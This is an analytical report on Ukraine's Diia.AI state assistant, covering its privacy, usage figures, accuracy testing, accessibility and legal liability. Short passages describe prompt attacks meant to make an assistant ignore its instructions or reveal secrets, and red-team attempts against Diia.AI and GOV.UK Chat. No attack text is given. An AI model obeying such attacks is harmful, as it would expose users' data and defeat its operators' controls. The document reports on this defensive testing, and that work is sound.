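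For now, the parliamentary ombudsman, Dmytro Lubinets, supervises data protection as well as other human rights. His office received 1,903 complaints about privacy breaches in 2026 by mid-August, according to UNN's *1903 звернення про порушення права на приватність надійшло цього року* (2026). He named the relatives of prisoners of war and displaced people among those at risk. The total covers every kind of privacy complaint, so little can be inferred from it about Diia, and nothing about voice recordings.

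In a column for LB.ua that month, Lubinets's office explained how people can ask an organisation what data it holds about them and file a complaint. A Diia.AI user could take the same steps, including asking the ministry where their recordings are. But enforcement is weak, because the ombudsman can't fine a ministry as EU regulators often can. Under Ukrainian law, courts impose the penalties, which are small.

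The ministry's most useful reply to its critics was its promise in October 2025 to add notices in Diia telling people who had viewed their data in the registers and why (Komersant Ukrainian, *"Diia" will notify Ukrainians about revision of their data in the registers*, 2025). The notices would draw on a monitoring system in Trembita, the state's data exchange system. They would help people spot an official who looks up a neighbour, or a thief who uses their account. They would not show what happens to a voice recording, because the connection to a speech company doesn't go through Trembita.

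### Attacks on the registers

On 19 December 2024, a cyberattack forced the Ministry of Justice to take its registers offline, including those of property, companies, births and marriages. Ukrainian officials blamed Russia. The pro-Russian group XakNet said it had copied the data and then deleted it, together with backups in Poland. The ministry restored the registers over the following weeks, so usable copies had survived.

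Services in Diia that depended on those registers stopped working, although Diia itself was not the target. An attack like that today would prevent Diia.AI from looking up a person's real estate or sole proprietorship. Income certificates would probably be unaffected.

The attack gives some support to the ministry's "data in transit" design. If Diia really keeps no copies of register data, someone who breaks into it can't steal whole registers all at once. For the same reason, keeping chats and recordings for a long time is risky, because it gives attackers more data to steal. A company abroad that held two years of Ukrainians' conversations with their government would be an attractive target for Russian intelligence, however good its security.

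Language models are also vulnerable to prompt attacks, in which someone words a message so that the system ignores its instructions or reveals secrets. The gateway limits how much personal data such a message could extract. Fedorov told The Record in 2025 that he was particularly concerned about these attacks, and that Ukraine had delayed some AI projects after its own testers found vulnerabilities. He also said the ministry had appointed a deputy minister for cybersecurity and cloud services, and had made security a separate line of management so that others could test each product independently. The ministry has not published the results of such a test for the voice mode.

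### Siaivo and the AI Factory

In the long term, the ministry plans to process more data inside Ukraine. Roman Kyslyi, who heads its AI centre, told 24 Канал in June 2026 that personal and other data "must stay in Ukraine", and gave this as the reason for building state computing infrastructure.

One part of the plan is Siaivo, a national language model that the ministry is developing with the Ukrainian mobile operator Kyivstar. The other is the AI Factory, a computing centre planned with the chipmaker NVIDIA, where the state could run Siaivo and other models.

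Siaivo had a version with 26 billion parameters (the numbers in a model that training adjusts) by the time Kyivstar reported on the third quarter of 2026. In late October, developers were still digitising texts from universities, research institutes and libraries to train it, according to EconoTimes. The ministry said in March that it expected the AI Factory to open later in 2026, but in mid-November EconoTimes still described it as a plan.

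The ministry builds the national model on Gemma, which Google lets anyone download, so the model isn't wholly Ukrainian. But Google receives nothing that people type into a copy running on a Ukrainian server, and it can't switch that copy off the way it switched off Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Kyslyi acknowledged that Ukraine could not compete with the largest American models on answer quality. He argued that smaller open models were good enough for most tasks if developers connected them to the right sources. Diia.AI fits this argument well because it already gives its model approved texts to answer from. A weaker model might still follow instructions less reliably or misunderstand more requests. Only a comparison on real questions would show how much worse it was.

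The ministry appears to have set no public date for moving Diia.AI to Siaivo or the AI Factory. Siaivo is a language model, so it would replace Gemini, which the ministry says already receives no raw personal data, but ElevenLabs would still receive the recordings and the spoken answers. To keep those in Ukraine, the ministry would also have to run speech recognition and synthesis there. Open recognisers for Ukrainian already exist, and the AI Factory could presumably run one, with some loss of accuracy or a less natural voice.

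Moving all data and processing back to Ukraine would be seriously risky in wartime. The ministry moved state data to Google's cloud because Russia was bombing buildings in Ukraine, and a large computing centre is a target that also uses a lot of electricity. Copies of the registers are clearly worth keeping abroad. Conversations with an assistant are different, because losing them would do little harm but a leak could do a lot. It would be sensible to process speech in Ukraine when possible, delete the recordings immediately, and let people type or use the ordinary forms during an outage.

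## What is known about use, accuracy and accessibility

By mid-June 2026, more than 350,000 people had used Diia.AI on the portal and 3 million had used it in the app. The ministry has not published how many of them got what they wanted, how often the assistant was wrong, or how many people have tried voice. The 85% and 90% resolution rates that news reports sometimes attribute to Diia.AI almost certainly belong to a separate support chatbot. Voice will probably make Diia easier for some people who struggle to type or read a screen, but it will do much less for people who can't get online or log in.

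### How many people have used it

The most detailed figures are for the portal's first day, when 4,364 people started 6,366 conversations and ordered 425 income certificates, according to dev.ua's *Let's make Ukraine an AI-friendly state*. Digital State UA's *World’s first national AI assistant?* gives a total for later that month. Koval's opinion piece for the Kyiv Independent, *What every government can learn from Ukraine's AI-powered public services*, gives the app's early totals. Every figure in the table comes from the ministry or its officials.

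| Period | Version | Users | Also counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day, September 2025 | Portal | 4,364 | 19,344 messages; 425 income certificates | dev.ua |
| First two weeks | Portal | 20,000 | 64,000 messages | Ministry of Digital Transformation |
| To late September 2025 | Portal | More than 35,000 | More than 1,000 documents | Digital State UA |
| To March 2026 | Portal | More than 200,000 | More than 6,000 income certificates | RBC-Ukraine |
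| To June 2026 | Portal | More than 350,000 | 2 million messages | EconoTimes |
| First 24 hours, May 2026 | App | 100,000 | Nothing else | Koval |
| First week | App | More than 1 million | Nothing else | Koval |
| First two weeks | App | Almost 2 million | Nothing else | РБК-Україна |
| First month | App | 3 million | Nothing else | EconoTimes |

The published user total for the portal has not changed since May. When Borniakov launched the app version, he said the portal had more than 350,000 users and about 2 million messages, according to glavnoe.in.ua's *Ukraine launches Diia.AI, the world’s first national AI agent for public services* (2026). Koval gave the same number of users three weeks later, and EconoTimes was still quoting it in mid-November. The true number must be higher by now, but without an update nobody outside the ministry can tell whether voice brought more people to the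 portal.

The day after the app launch, dev.ua reported very different numbers, writing that the portal assistant had issued more than 350,000 "references" and received more than 6 million requests. "References" is evidently a translation of *dovidky*, certificates, but the figure is almost certainly the number of users, mislabeled. The ministry had counted about 6,000 certificates in March, so if the figure were certificates, people would have had to order more than 340,000 in the following two months. The whole of Diia took three and a half months to issue 380,000 in early 2025. The 6 million requests are harder to explain. They may include technical calls between Diia's systems, or the number may be wrong.

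Koval counts more than 7 million portal users and more than 24 million app users, so the assistant had reached about 5% of portal users in nine months and about 12% of app users in one month. The portal assistant had received two million messages by mid-May, or about 235,000 a month, which is roughly what the developers expected. According to the Ministry of Digital Transformation, Ovcharenko had planned for 150,000 requests a month and said in October 2025 that the number would reach 300,000.

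In the app, about a million people tried the assistant in each of the first two weeks, and another million over the rest of the month. A new button in an app with 24 million users will attract many people who try it once out of curiosity. The number who came back would be more informative, but the ministry hasn't published it.

### What people got out of it

The user totals presumably include people who write "hello" and close the chat. The number of certificates issued is a better measure of what Diia.AI achieved. By March 2026 the portal assistant had issued about 3 certificates for every 100 users, the same ratio as in September 2025 but down from almost 10 on the first day.

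The assistant's 425 certificates on the first day were 23% of all income certificates ordered that day, which makes the total about 1,850. The Ministry of Digital Transformation was still citing this share as "one-quarter" in March 2026. By then the assistant had averaged about 30 certificates a day. If overall demand was the same as on the first day, the assistant's share had dropped to less than 2%. Nearly everyone who needed an income certificate was still using the ordinary form, perhaps because it is short and they already knew where to find it.

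The figure of three certificates per 100 users doesn't show how often people got what they needed. Many probably wanted only an explanation or a look at their own insurance record, and the figure leaves them out even if they got it. It also counts certificates ordered for the wrong year. Portal users had sent about 6 messages each by June, but this doesn't show success either, because a user could have asked several questions and got good answers or had to keep rephrasing one question.

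Press reports often ignore this difference. Koval told РБК-Україна that almost 2 million people had used the assistant in the app, but in the summary above the interview this became 2 million people it had "helped". EconoTimes wrote that 3 million people used the app's agent "to generate records and pay fines". The ministry appears to have published no count of residence certificates issued or fines paid through the chat, and it is very unlikely that all 3 million people did one or the other.

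Neither the Ministry of Digital Transformation nor Kitsoft gave any figures for voice when they presented it on launch day, and none seem to have been published in the nearly five months since. The ministry could easily count how many people have turned voice on, because users have to do so in the settings. It would be more useful to know how many tried voice once and went back to typing.

### The 85% and 90% claims

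In September 2025 Komersant Ukrainian reported, citing the Ministry of Digital Transformation, that Diia.AI "closes about 85% of citizens' requests". The article was about the partnership with Google, but the ministry's own text about that partnership doesn't include the figure. dev.ua's *AI consultant "Diia" independently conducted over 500,000 dialogues with citizens* gives the same figure for the AI consultant of Diia's support team, so Komersant Ukrainian most likely confused that consultant with Diia.AI.

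The support consultant is a separate product from Diia.AI. It answers people who write to Diia's support team, and it began in June 2025 as a ChatGPT-based tool in Telegram, Viber and Facebook Messenger, according to Babel's *More than half of the requests in “Diia” are already processed*. UNN's *AI consultant processed 90% of requests in Diia without operator involvement* reported that it was running on Microsoft's cloud by the time it had resolved a million conversations. Its results are therefore not evidence about Diia.AI, which uses another company's model and is meant to carry out services as well as answer questions. The two are easy to confuse because RBC-Ukraine ended an article about Diia.AI with the support team's 90% figure without saying that it came from a different system.

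The ministry measured the support figures itself, and it's unclear what they are percentages of. In its first weeks the consultant closed "more than half" of requests, but it covered only 45 services, which accounted for about 65% of questions to the support team. If the figure meant just over half of the requests about those services, the consultant closed only about a third of all requests.

The figures for July 2025 are more confusing. dev.ua reports that the consultant closed 198,164 of 251,627 requests, or 79%, and that 27,800 of these were closed without an operator. Taken literally, these figures mean the AI resolved only 11% of requests on its own that month. But dev.ua's *27,800 requests were closed by AI without operator participation* (2025), published that July, also said that the AI was processing more than half of the calls to the contact centre. Since 27,800 is far less than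 half of 251,627, the two numbers probably cover different periods or count different things.

By early 2026 the claimed share of questions resolved without an operator was more than 90%, across more than 165 services. According to UNN, no operator takes part in these conversations, and the consultant asks at the end whether it has resolved the question. UNN doesn't explain how a conversation is counted if the person never replies. If 50 out of 100 people answered "yes", 10 went to an operator and 40 closed the window, the consultant would have handled 90 conversations without an operator, but only 50 people would have confirmed that it helped them. Some of the other 40 may have been satisfied, and some may have given up. Even a "yes" shows only that the person believed the answer, not that it was correct.

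The support team's other results are more convincing because they are easier to count. The share of people who found all operators busy fell from 5–7% to less than 0.01%, and the operators' workload fell by 79%. The Ministry of Digital Transformation says the consultant replies in about five seconds, so people who would have waited for a reply, or received none, now at least get a quick one.

### Satisfaction and time saved

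Apolitical reports user satisfaction with Diia.AI of "above 80%" but does not give the number of respondents, the question or the scale. Its case study, written with acknowledged help from AI, mostly repeats official material, so the figure probably came from the ministry. Satisfaction at that level would not be exceptional, since 75% of respondents in Sapiens' *GovTech Pulse Research* (2025), a Ukrainian survey, were satisfied with government digital services in general and only 3–4% were dissatisfied.

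If the 80% comes from the ratings under each answer, it also leaves out people who chose not to rate. The ministry should publish these ratings and the share of answers that receive one. The ratings would at least show which services cause the most trouble.

Apolitical also gives a projected saving of more than a million hours of citizens' time a year. The portal assistant was gaining about half a million users a year, so each would have to save about two hours, which is a lot for people who mostly asked a few questions. The projection is more believable if it is based on as many users as the app has, but Apolitical doesn't give the assumptions.

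### Has anyone tested it independently?

No journalist or researcher appears to have published a systematic test of Diia.AI's answers, either typed or spoken. In its own tests before the 2025 launch, the ministry mainly tried to make the assistant misbehave. It still publishes no error rate, which razomua.media has complained about.

Testing Diia.AI's accuracy is difficult partly because users have to log in. A researcher who wants to put 1,000 questions to an ordinary chatbot can usually write a program to do it. With Diia.AI, the questions would come from a real person's government account, and the software might treat a long run of them as an attack. A smaller test could still take 100 rules about deadlines and eligibility from current legislation, ask about each one in everyday language, and have a lawyer mark the answers. A newspaper could do this in a week or two.

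### How Britain tested its assistant

GOV.UK Chat, which only answers questions, is an example of what a government can choose to publish about an AI service. The Government Digital Service, which builds it, officially launched it in the GOV.UK app on 14 May 2026, the same day Diia.AI reached Diia's app. Its *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports more than 7,800 people and 15,000 questions in the weeks before the launch, when the feature was available but unadvertised. These figures are far smaller than Diia.AI's, but the evidence about quality is much better.

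Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two earlier public pilots. In one, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a website, and in the other, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in a test version of the app over four weeks. For the website, the researchers scored 1,084 questions and answers, gave 99 people five timed tasks each, analysed 576 survey responses and had 15 people keep a diary for a week. For the app, they reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions that were within the assistant's scope. They did not rely on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

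Subject experts and automated tools judged the answers, counting one as accurate only if it met all the standards of published guidance. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest measurement to 90% in the latest. The assistant answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% refers only to answers it gave, then out of 100 such questions about 79 got an accurate answer, 9 got a flawed one and 12 got none. Many of the flawed answers dealt with only part of the question. Incomplete answers are usually less harmful than ones that state a false rule, unless they leave out something like a deadline.

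Diia.AI could be better or worse than this, but at its scale even a seemingly small error rate would affect many people. If one in ten of the portal's 2 million messages had received a flawed answer, the total would be 200,000.

The pilots also recorded 508 attempts to trick the assistant into an inappropriate or harmful response, about 2% of all questions. The Government Digital Service says its filters stopped every one. By comparison, Borniakov's remark that attacks were "a very large part" of requests on the Diia portal seems rather high. Ukrainians may well have made more attempts, given the war and the publicity, or the ministry may have counted vague and silly messages that the British team would have classified differently.

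Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists six qualities on which engineers score each version of the assistant: whether its answers stick to the retrieved text, address the question, are factually correct and are complete, and whether it performs consistently and avoids inappropriate content. After release, software monitors live conversations and flags possible problems for staff to review. Consistency would be especially worth measuring in Diia.AI, since Fedorov warned that identical questions may get different answers.

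The British evaluation has weak points too. The team that built the assistant also graded it. In a survey of people who used it in the app, 73% found it useful and 64% were satisfied, but the app study had only 45 survey responses. The usual formula for the margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the measured share and n is the number of people. For 64% of 45 people, this gives about 14 percentage points either way, so true satisfaction could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 78%. The accuracy figures are firmer, because a review of more than 1,000 answers has a margin of about 2 points.

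The average answer took 10.7 seconds. People in the pilots tolerated this but were more satisfied when researchers simulated faster replies. A silence of nearly 11 seconds would make a spoken conversation close to unusable.

Academic benchmarks (fixed sets of questions for comparing models) are another option. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) covers questions that citizens ask. *CIVI* (2026) has 4,097 expert-verified multiple-choice questions from 576 official web pages in three mainly English-speaking federal democracies. It tests ten models and records whether each searched the web and whether it cited government sources, which helps to show why an answer was wrong. The paper mentions New York City's MyCity chatbot, which gave illegal advice in several areas of regulation, as a reason for such tests.

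The *CIVI* method isn't tied to any country, so Ukrainian researchers could build a version from Ukrainian law and Diia's service descriptions. It would test a model's knowledge of the rules with four-option multiple-choice questions. Diia.AI users don't choose from four options, so the test would miss much of what can go wrong in a real request, and it wouldn't cover speech at all.

### What a test of the voice mode would need

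A proper test of voice would give people tasks as well as measure how many words the software gets wrong. A tester might ask someone to order an income certificate for the first quarter of 2026 aloud, in their own words, and then check the document that arrives. The same person would do a similar task by typing. If 95% of typed requests and 85% of spoken ones succeeded, the 10-point difference would be a fair estimate of how much less accurate voice is. The success rate for voice alone wouldn't show whether failures came from misheard words or from gaps in the approved texts.

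Who takes part in a test of voice matters more than the total number of tasks. With 1,000 tasks and a success rate of 90%, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points. If only 50 of those tasks came from blind users, the margin for that group would be about 8 points, or more if a few people did several tasks each. A random sample of portal users would mostly show how well voice works for people who could have typed. The ministry would need to recruit extra older people, blind people, people with speech difficulties and speakers of surzhyk, and report results for each group separately.

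### Who stands to gain

The ministry introduced voice as a way to include people who find it hard to type or read from a screen. InternetUA also mentions people with impaired movement and those who struggle with small print. Koval called voice "a question of inclusion" before the launch. Neither the ministry nor Kitsoft described any trial with such users when they presented the feature.

Voice most clearly helps people who see and hear well but have difficulty typing. Someone with a tremor, arthritis or an injured hand can press one button, explain a complicated situation aloud, and read the answer at their own pace. The longer the question, the more effort this saves. People who have trouble reading small print also benefit, but less, because they could already enlarge the text in their browser.

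How much voice helps blind people depends on the rest of the portal. Many can already type well and use a screen reader, software that reads aloud what is on the screen. They can log in and switch on voice mode only if the developers have properly labelled every step for a screen reader. The certificate they receive must be readable too.

Ukraine's 2025 survey of digital skills included visually impaired people for the first time, and only 3% of them reported above-basic skills. Digital State UA attributes this mainly to digital services that work poorly with assistive technology. The people surveyed were already very active online, so they didn't need a chatbot to get started. Making the portal's pages work better with assistive technology would help them with every service on it, while Diia.AI can issue only one document there. The ministry should work on both, but it should start with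 the pages.

Older people are the other group that officials mention most. The Ukrainian Media and Communication Institute's *Artificial Intelligence for Older Adults* (2026) used focus groups and found that people over 60 are open to using AI, contrary to the stereotype. Focus groups can show that some people are willing, but not how many. In the Sapiens survey, 35% of people over 60 supported the development of AI, compared with three-quarters of those aged 16 to 19. People who don't support AI in general may still be willing to ask it about a pension, and many may change their minds if it works for a neighbour.

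### Who is still left out

In the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology's annual survey for 2025, 59% of Ukrainians had used an electronic government service in the past year, up from 55%, and 38% had used none, according to the United Nations agency that supports the research (UNDP, 2026). Ukrinform's *Nearly 60% of Ukrainians use digital government services, most often through Diia* (2026) reports that 48% of those who used such services did so in Diia. The interviews took place in September and October, so the results do not reflect use of voice.

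UNDP's *Як українці користувалися електронними послугами та інтернетом у 2025 році* (2026) reports that 96% of people under 30 used the internet daily, compared with 47% of those over 70. The gap between richer and poorer people had also grown. hmh.news reported that 92% of Ukrainians used the internet daily according to the separate digital skills survey, but an average like that can easily hide lower use among the oldest people.

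People who used no services said they had no need, lacked the skills, did not trust electronic services or had no device with internet access. Voice can help only with the lack of skills, and only in part. The share who gave that reason fell from 44% to 22%, according to dev.ua's *Every second Ukrainian uses digital government services* (2026). The 22% is probably a share of the people who used no services, since they were the ones asked for a reason, although Media Center Ukraine's *Digital services use and adoption among Ukraine’s seniors surge to 39%* (2026) presents it as a share of all Ukrainians. That would be about 8% of the population. Some of them would find it easier to speak than to fill in a form, but they would have to log in first.

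Logging in may be the hardest part, since a person who can't manage a form will probably also find it hard to obtain and use an electronic signature. With Diia.Signature, even someone who talks to Diia.AI on a computer needs a smartphone to log in. One advantage of starting on the portal was that voice mode works on a computer, whereas GOV.UK Chat is available only in a smartphone app. When a reader of the GOV.UK Chat launch announcement asked about people without smartphones, the Government Digital Service could only point to the ordinary website and promise to explore a web version.

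Parkinson's disease, strokes and cerebral palsy can affect both the hands and the voice, so some of the people who most need an alternative to typing also have the speech that is hardest for software to recognise. Speech recognition software is trained mostly on fluent speakers and tends to do worse with slurred, halting or very quiet speech. Voice is no more inclusive than a keyboard for users who have to keep repeating their requests. Deaf people gain nothing from it, and people who share a room may not want to discuss their income aloud. All of these users can keep typing, so adding voice does them no harm as long as the ministry keeps improving the text version too.

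Even without voice, the share of older people using digital services rose from 26% to 39% in a single year, the largest increase of any age group, according to Media Center Ukraine. Relatives, training and wartime necessity probably all contributed. If the share rises again in the next survey, that alone won't show whether voice contributed.

The voice mode will probably do more to help people who already use Diia with some difficulty than to bring in new users. An ordinary phone call is better for people who are offline, because it needs no browser, settings or electronic signature, and almost everyone over 70 knows how to make one. The assistant planned for the ministry's hotline may therefore do more for inclusion than the one on the portal, even though it gives advice and callers would still have to get any document some other way.

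## Who is responsible when the assistant is wrong

If Diia.AI makes a mistake, the state is most likely responsible, but people will find it much easier to get a wrong document replaced than to get compensation for wrong advice. Ukraine has no AI law, so ordinary administrative and civil law would apply. No Ukrainian court appears to have published a ruling about an answer from Diia.AI.

Vladyslav Mykhailychenko, a Ukrainian compliance lawyer, points out in Закон і Бізнес's *Хто відповість за помилку ШІ в юридичній практиці* (2026) that AI has no legal standing and pays no fines, so a person always answers for the result. The OECD entry *Diia AI Assistant* lists the ministry and its AI centre as the responsible organisation. Users have no contract with Google, ElevenLabs or Kitsoft. Someone who lost money because of an error would normally claim against the state, which could then try to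 recover the money from a supplier.

### What "open beta" changes

The ministry launched the app version as an open beta that was "still learning" and asked people to help test it. The same announcement said that Google's platform "guarantees" accurate answers. A user could fairly conclude that the assistant's answers are reliable enough to act on.

A beta label has no special status in Ukrainian law. An income certificate ordered through the chat carries the same seal as any other, so the label doesn't make it less official. The label matters more for advice, because a court might ask whether it was reasonable to rely on an answer from unfinished software.

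It is unclear whether Diia.AI's terms of use exclude liability for wrong answers. If they do, the exclusion probably wouldn't defeat a claim against the state, since the right to compensation comes from the constitution. The government has given the assistant a legal basis by amending the portal's regulation to cover AI that provides information and makes services easier to obtain, according to UNN's *Identification from 14 years old and AI technologies*. The amendment also bars users from entering or collecting data with bots and scripts, so independent testers would have to enter their questions by hand.

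A plain warning would help users more than a clause in the terms. Uzbekistan's Single Portal of Interactive Public Services warns people that AI content may be inaccurate or out of date. In voice mode, the assistant would need to say such a warning aloud, at least before answers about deadlines and eligibility.

### Wrong advice

Suppose Diia.AI wrongly tells a sole proprietor that her tax group allows her to sell services to companies, and the tax service later fines her for doing so.

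She can't appeal against the chat answer itself. Ukrainian administrative law lets people challenge an administrative act, which is a public body's decision that creates, changes or ends a particular person's rights or duties. The answer did none of this, since the rules for her tax group were the same before and after she asked.

Some official advice does protect people who follow it. If she had asked the tax service for an individual tax consultation, a formal written reply that the service registers, the Tax Code would have protected her from a fine even if the service later changed its view. A Diia.AI answer comes from a different body and doesn't go through that procedure.

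She could still claim damages. Article 56 of the constitution entitles people to compensation from the state for harm caused by the unlawful decisions, actions or inaction of public bodies. Under Article 1173 of the Civil Code, the state pays whether or not the body was at fault. She would have to prove that the ministry acted unlawfully and that this caused her loss, but not that the developers were careless.

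Unlawfulness would be the hardest element to prove. Her best argument may be the 2011 Law on Access to Public Information, which requires public bodies to provide accurate and complete information. The ministry could reply that it had warned her the assistant was a beta, and that the correct rule was available in the Tax Code. Her claim is reasonable, but it could fail.

Air Canada lost a similar argument. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It answered that customers could claim the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket, but linked to the real policy, which didn't allow claims after travel. Moffatt kept a screenshot, flew, and applied for the discount, but the airline refused.

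Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, rejected this argument. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its answers accurate. Customers also had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. Air Canada said it would comply, and the chatbot seemed to have been removed from its site within days of the press coverage.

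The ruling doesn't bind other Canadian courts or Ukrainian ones, and Moffatt was a paying customer. But its reasoning about websites fits Diia well. People go to the portal because it is the official source, and it would be odd to expect them to check each answer against the legislation. Courts elsewhere may be reaching similar conclusions. ZN.UA reported that a German court held Google responsible in 2026 for a false statement in AI Overview, its AI-written summary of search results.

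Moffatt had a screenshot of his chat, and people who act on an important answer from Diia.AI should also keep a copy, with the date.

### A wrong document

An income certificate has legal weight that a chat answer lacks. The 2012 Law on Administrative Services treats certificates and register extracts like other administrative services because they confirm a legal status or a fact. A bank can act on the certificate without asking how the customer ordered it.

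A user whose certificate covers the wrong months can order another. If the income figure is wrong, the user has to ask the employer to correct its report or take the matter to the tax service, because the ministry can't change the figure.

The Law on Administrative Procedure, in force since December 2023, gives people stronger rights when a public body decides their case. In general, the body must hear a person before deciding against them, give its reasons and explain how to appeal. The person then has 30 days to complain to a higher authority or a complaints commission, and usually six months to go to an administrative court. Lawyers could argue about whether a certificate that only repeats figures counts as a decision, but a refusal to issue one would be much easier to challenge.

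If Diia.AI wrongly tells a woman that she doesn't qualify for compensation for her damaged home, she may never apply, and then the commission will never issue a refusal that she could appeal. People in her position should apply anyway, because only a formal refusal gives them the right to reasons and an appeal. The assistant should explain this whenever it tells someone they don't qualify.

The government is still adapting these rights to online services. The law on electronic public services already provides for services that run automatically. A draft amendment from 2026 would add rules on how public bodies consider and decide administrative cases in such services.

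### An action the user did not intend

So far, the worst result on the portal is an unwanted income certificate. If the ministry adds the car sales Borniakov has talked about, the Civil Code would let a court cancel a sale based on a serious mistake. But the seller would have to sue, and might owe the buyer compensation if the seller's carelessness contributed to the mistake.

The ministry's guide to AI agents would put most of the responsibility for such errors on the organisation that runs the agent. In its example, a sales agent quotes a customer the wrong price. The company must honour the price or cover the customer's loss, and "a robot did it" is no legal defence. By the same logic, the ministry should put things right when Diia.AI acts on a request nobody made.

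The guide isn't law. It assigns responsibility according to how independently a system works. At its second level of autonomy, the user who confirms each action is responsible, while at the third it is whoever supervises the system. The guide's summary table puts Diia.AI at the third level, but its chapter on the second level presents it as a Ukrainian example.

If Diia.AI started asking people to confirm their orders, the ministry could argue that a user who answered "yes" accepted the result. That would be fair if the assistant had read the details out clearly, but much less fair if the recogniser had mistaken a "no" for a "yes". The ministry should therefore ask for a button press before any action that is hard to undo.

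### How to reach a person

People who write to Diia's support team reach its AI consultant first, and human operators only if the consultant can't resolve the problem. Complaints about Diia.AI therefore go to another AI system first.

Operators can explain a service or report a fault, but they can't overturn a decision by the tax service or a compensation commission. A person who wants a formal reply can write to the ministry under the Law on Citizens' Appeals, which generally gives public bodies a month to answer, a deadline that doesn't apply to a dislike left in the chat.

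The ministry could make this much easier with a button that sends the conversation to an official and gives the user a reference number. Its guide recommends that organisations explain how people can reach a human operator about their personal data. Doing the same for wrong answers would make sense.

### Ukraine's rules on AI

Ukraine has chosen to start with voluntary commitments and legislate later, to give companies time to prepare. The ministry set out this approach in a 2024 white paper. Its April 2026 guide describes a sequence that starts with general and sectoral recommendations and ends with a law modelled on the EU's AI Act. Some companies signed a declaration on self-regulation, and a voluntary code of conduct from December 2024 sets out ethical principles for businesses.

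These documents offer little help to someone who has received a wrong answer from the state. The code applies to companies, and nobody can sue over a breach of a recommendation. The ministry writes the guidance, develops the assistant and would presumably help draft the law, which is a good reason to give supervision to another body.

A draft law *Про штучний інтелект*, published in May 2026, follows the European model. It would cover AI systems and general-purpose models and provide for supervision of both. In August, Економічна правда was still advising businesses on how to protect themselves until there was a law.

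The government has meanwhile regulated AI in public services piece by piece. In June 2026 it adopted a resolution allowing AI on the platform used by Ukraine's administrative service centres, according to dev.ua's *Artificial intelligence will speed up the work of ASCs*. The draft resolution gave users the right to use AI and let the state enterprise DIIA set the procedure with the ministry's agreement, but had no provision on what happens when the AI is wrong.

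The Council of Europe's convention on AI would add duties for public bodies. It requires countries to provide effective ways to complain when AI violates human rights and, where appropriate, to make sure people know they are dealing with a machine. Ukraine appears to have signed the convention in May 2025, but it must ratify it before the duties are binding. It is unclear whether it has done so.

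### What the EU's AI Act would require

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, less than three weeks after the voice launch. Amendments in July kept that date but postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the lawyer Vladyslav Kaprytsia explained in *ШІ у вашому продукті* (2026).

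Diia.AI would easily meet the disclosure duty on the portal, where "AI" is part of its name and users switch voice on themselves. But a caller who hears a natural voice may well assume it belongs to an official, so the assistant planned for the ministry's hotline should identify itself as an AI at the start of the call. Article 50 also requires providers to mark synthetic speech in a way that software can detect.

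Kaprytsia notes that the act can apply to companies outside the EU when people inside it use their systems' output. Millions of Ukrainians live in the EU and some of them use Diia, so on a literal reading the act might already cover Diia.AI. An EU regulator seems unlikely to fine a Ukrainian ministry, though. The practical pressure comes from Ukraine's application to join the EU, which requires it to adopt EU law.

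The high-risk rules would require much more, including risk management, human oversight and detailed records. They cover AI that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits. Ordering an income certificate involves no such assessment. Diia's planned benefit recommendations might, if AI determined who was eligible. If fixed rules determined eligibility instead, the ministry would have a good argument that the high-risk rules don't apply.

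### Launch early or test first?

The ministry's case for launching early is that real use shows what to fix. Koval told РБК-Україна in June 2026 that the main priority was to collect feedback and keep improving the system from people's experience, and that every conversation made the assistant smarter. Borniakov could cite the portal, whose developers strengthened its protections after users tried to break it. Kyslyi, the head of the ministry's AI centre, believes Ukraine is in no position to be cautious in the AI race, according to 24 Канал's summary of his view. Delay would also leave people who can't find the right service today without the assistant's help.

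New York City's mayor, Eric Adams, made much the same case for the city's business chatbot, which opened as a pilot in October 2023. In March 2024, journalists at The Markup found that it was advising people to break the law. It told employers they could take a share of workers' tips, and landlords they could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. Adams kept it online, arguing that a pilot has to run in the real world before its problems can be fixed. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, replied that the city was releasing unproven software without oversight.

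The city added stronger warnings, telling users not to treat the answers as legal advice. These helped protect the city but undermined the reason for having a chatbot about business rules. In January 2026 the next mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he would shut the chatbot down because it was practically unusable.

People who want testing first argue that those who rely on a public service haven't agreed to test it, and that a mistake harms the worst-off most. The ministry's guide supports them on several points. It recommends that organisations model how an agent could cause harm before launch, estimate how likely and how serious each kind of harm is, and assess the effect on human rights. The ministry's own tests before the portal launch dealt mostly with attacks.

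Launching early was reasonable for the income certificate, because the user can see a mistake and order a new one. The case for launching early is much weaker for advice on deadlines and eligibility, because a person who wrongly believes they have no claim doesn't know there is a mistake to report. Officials should check a large sample of those answers both before and after each new service opens, and the ministry should publish how many were right.
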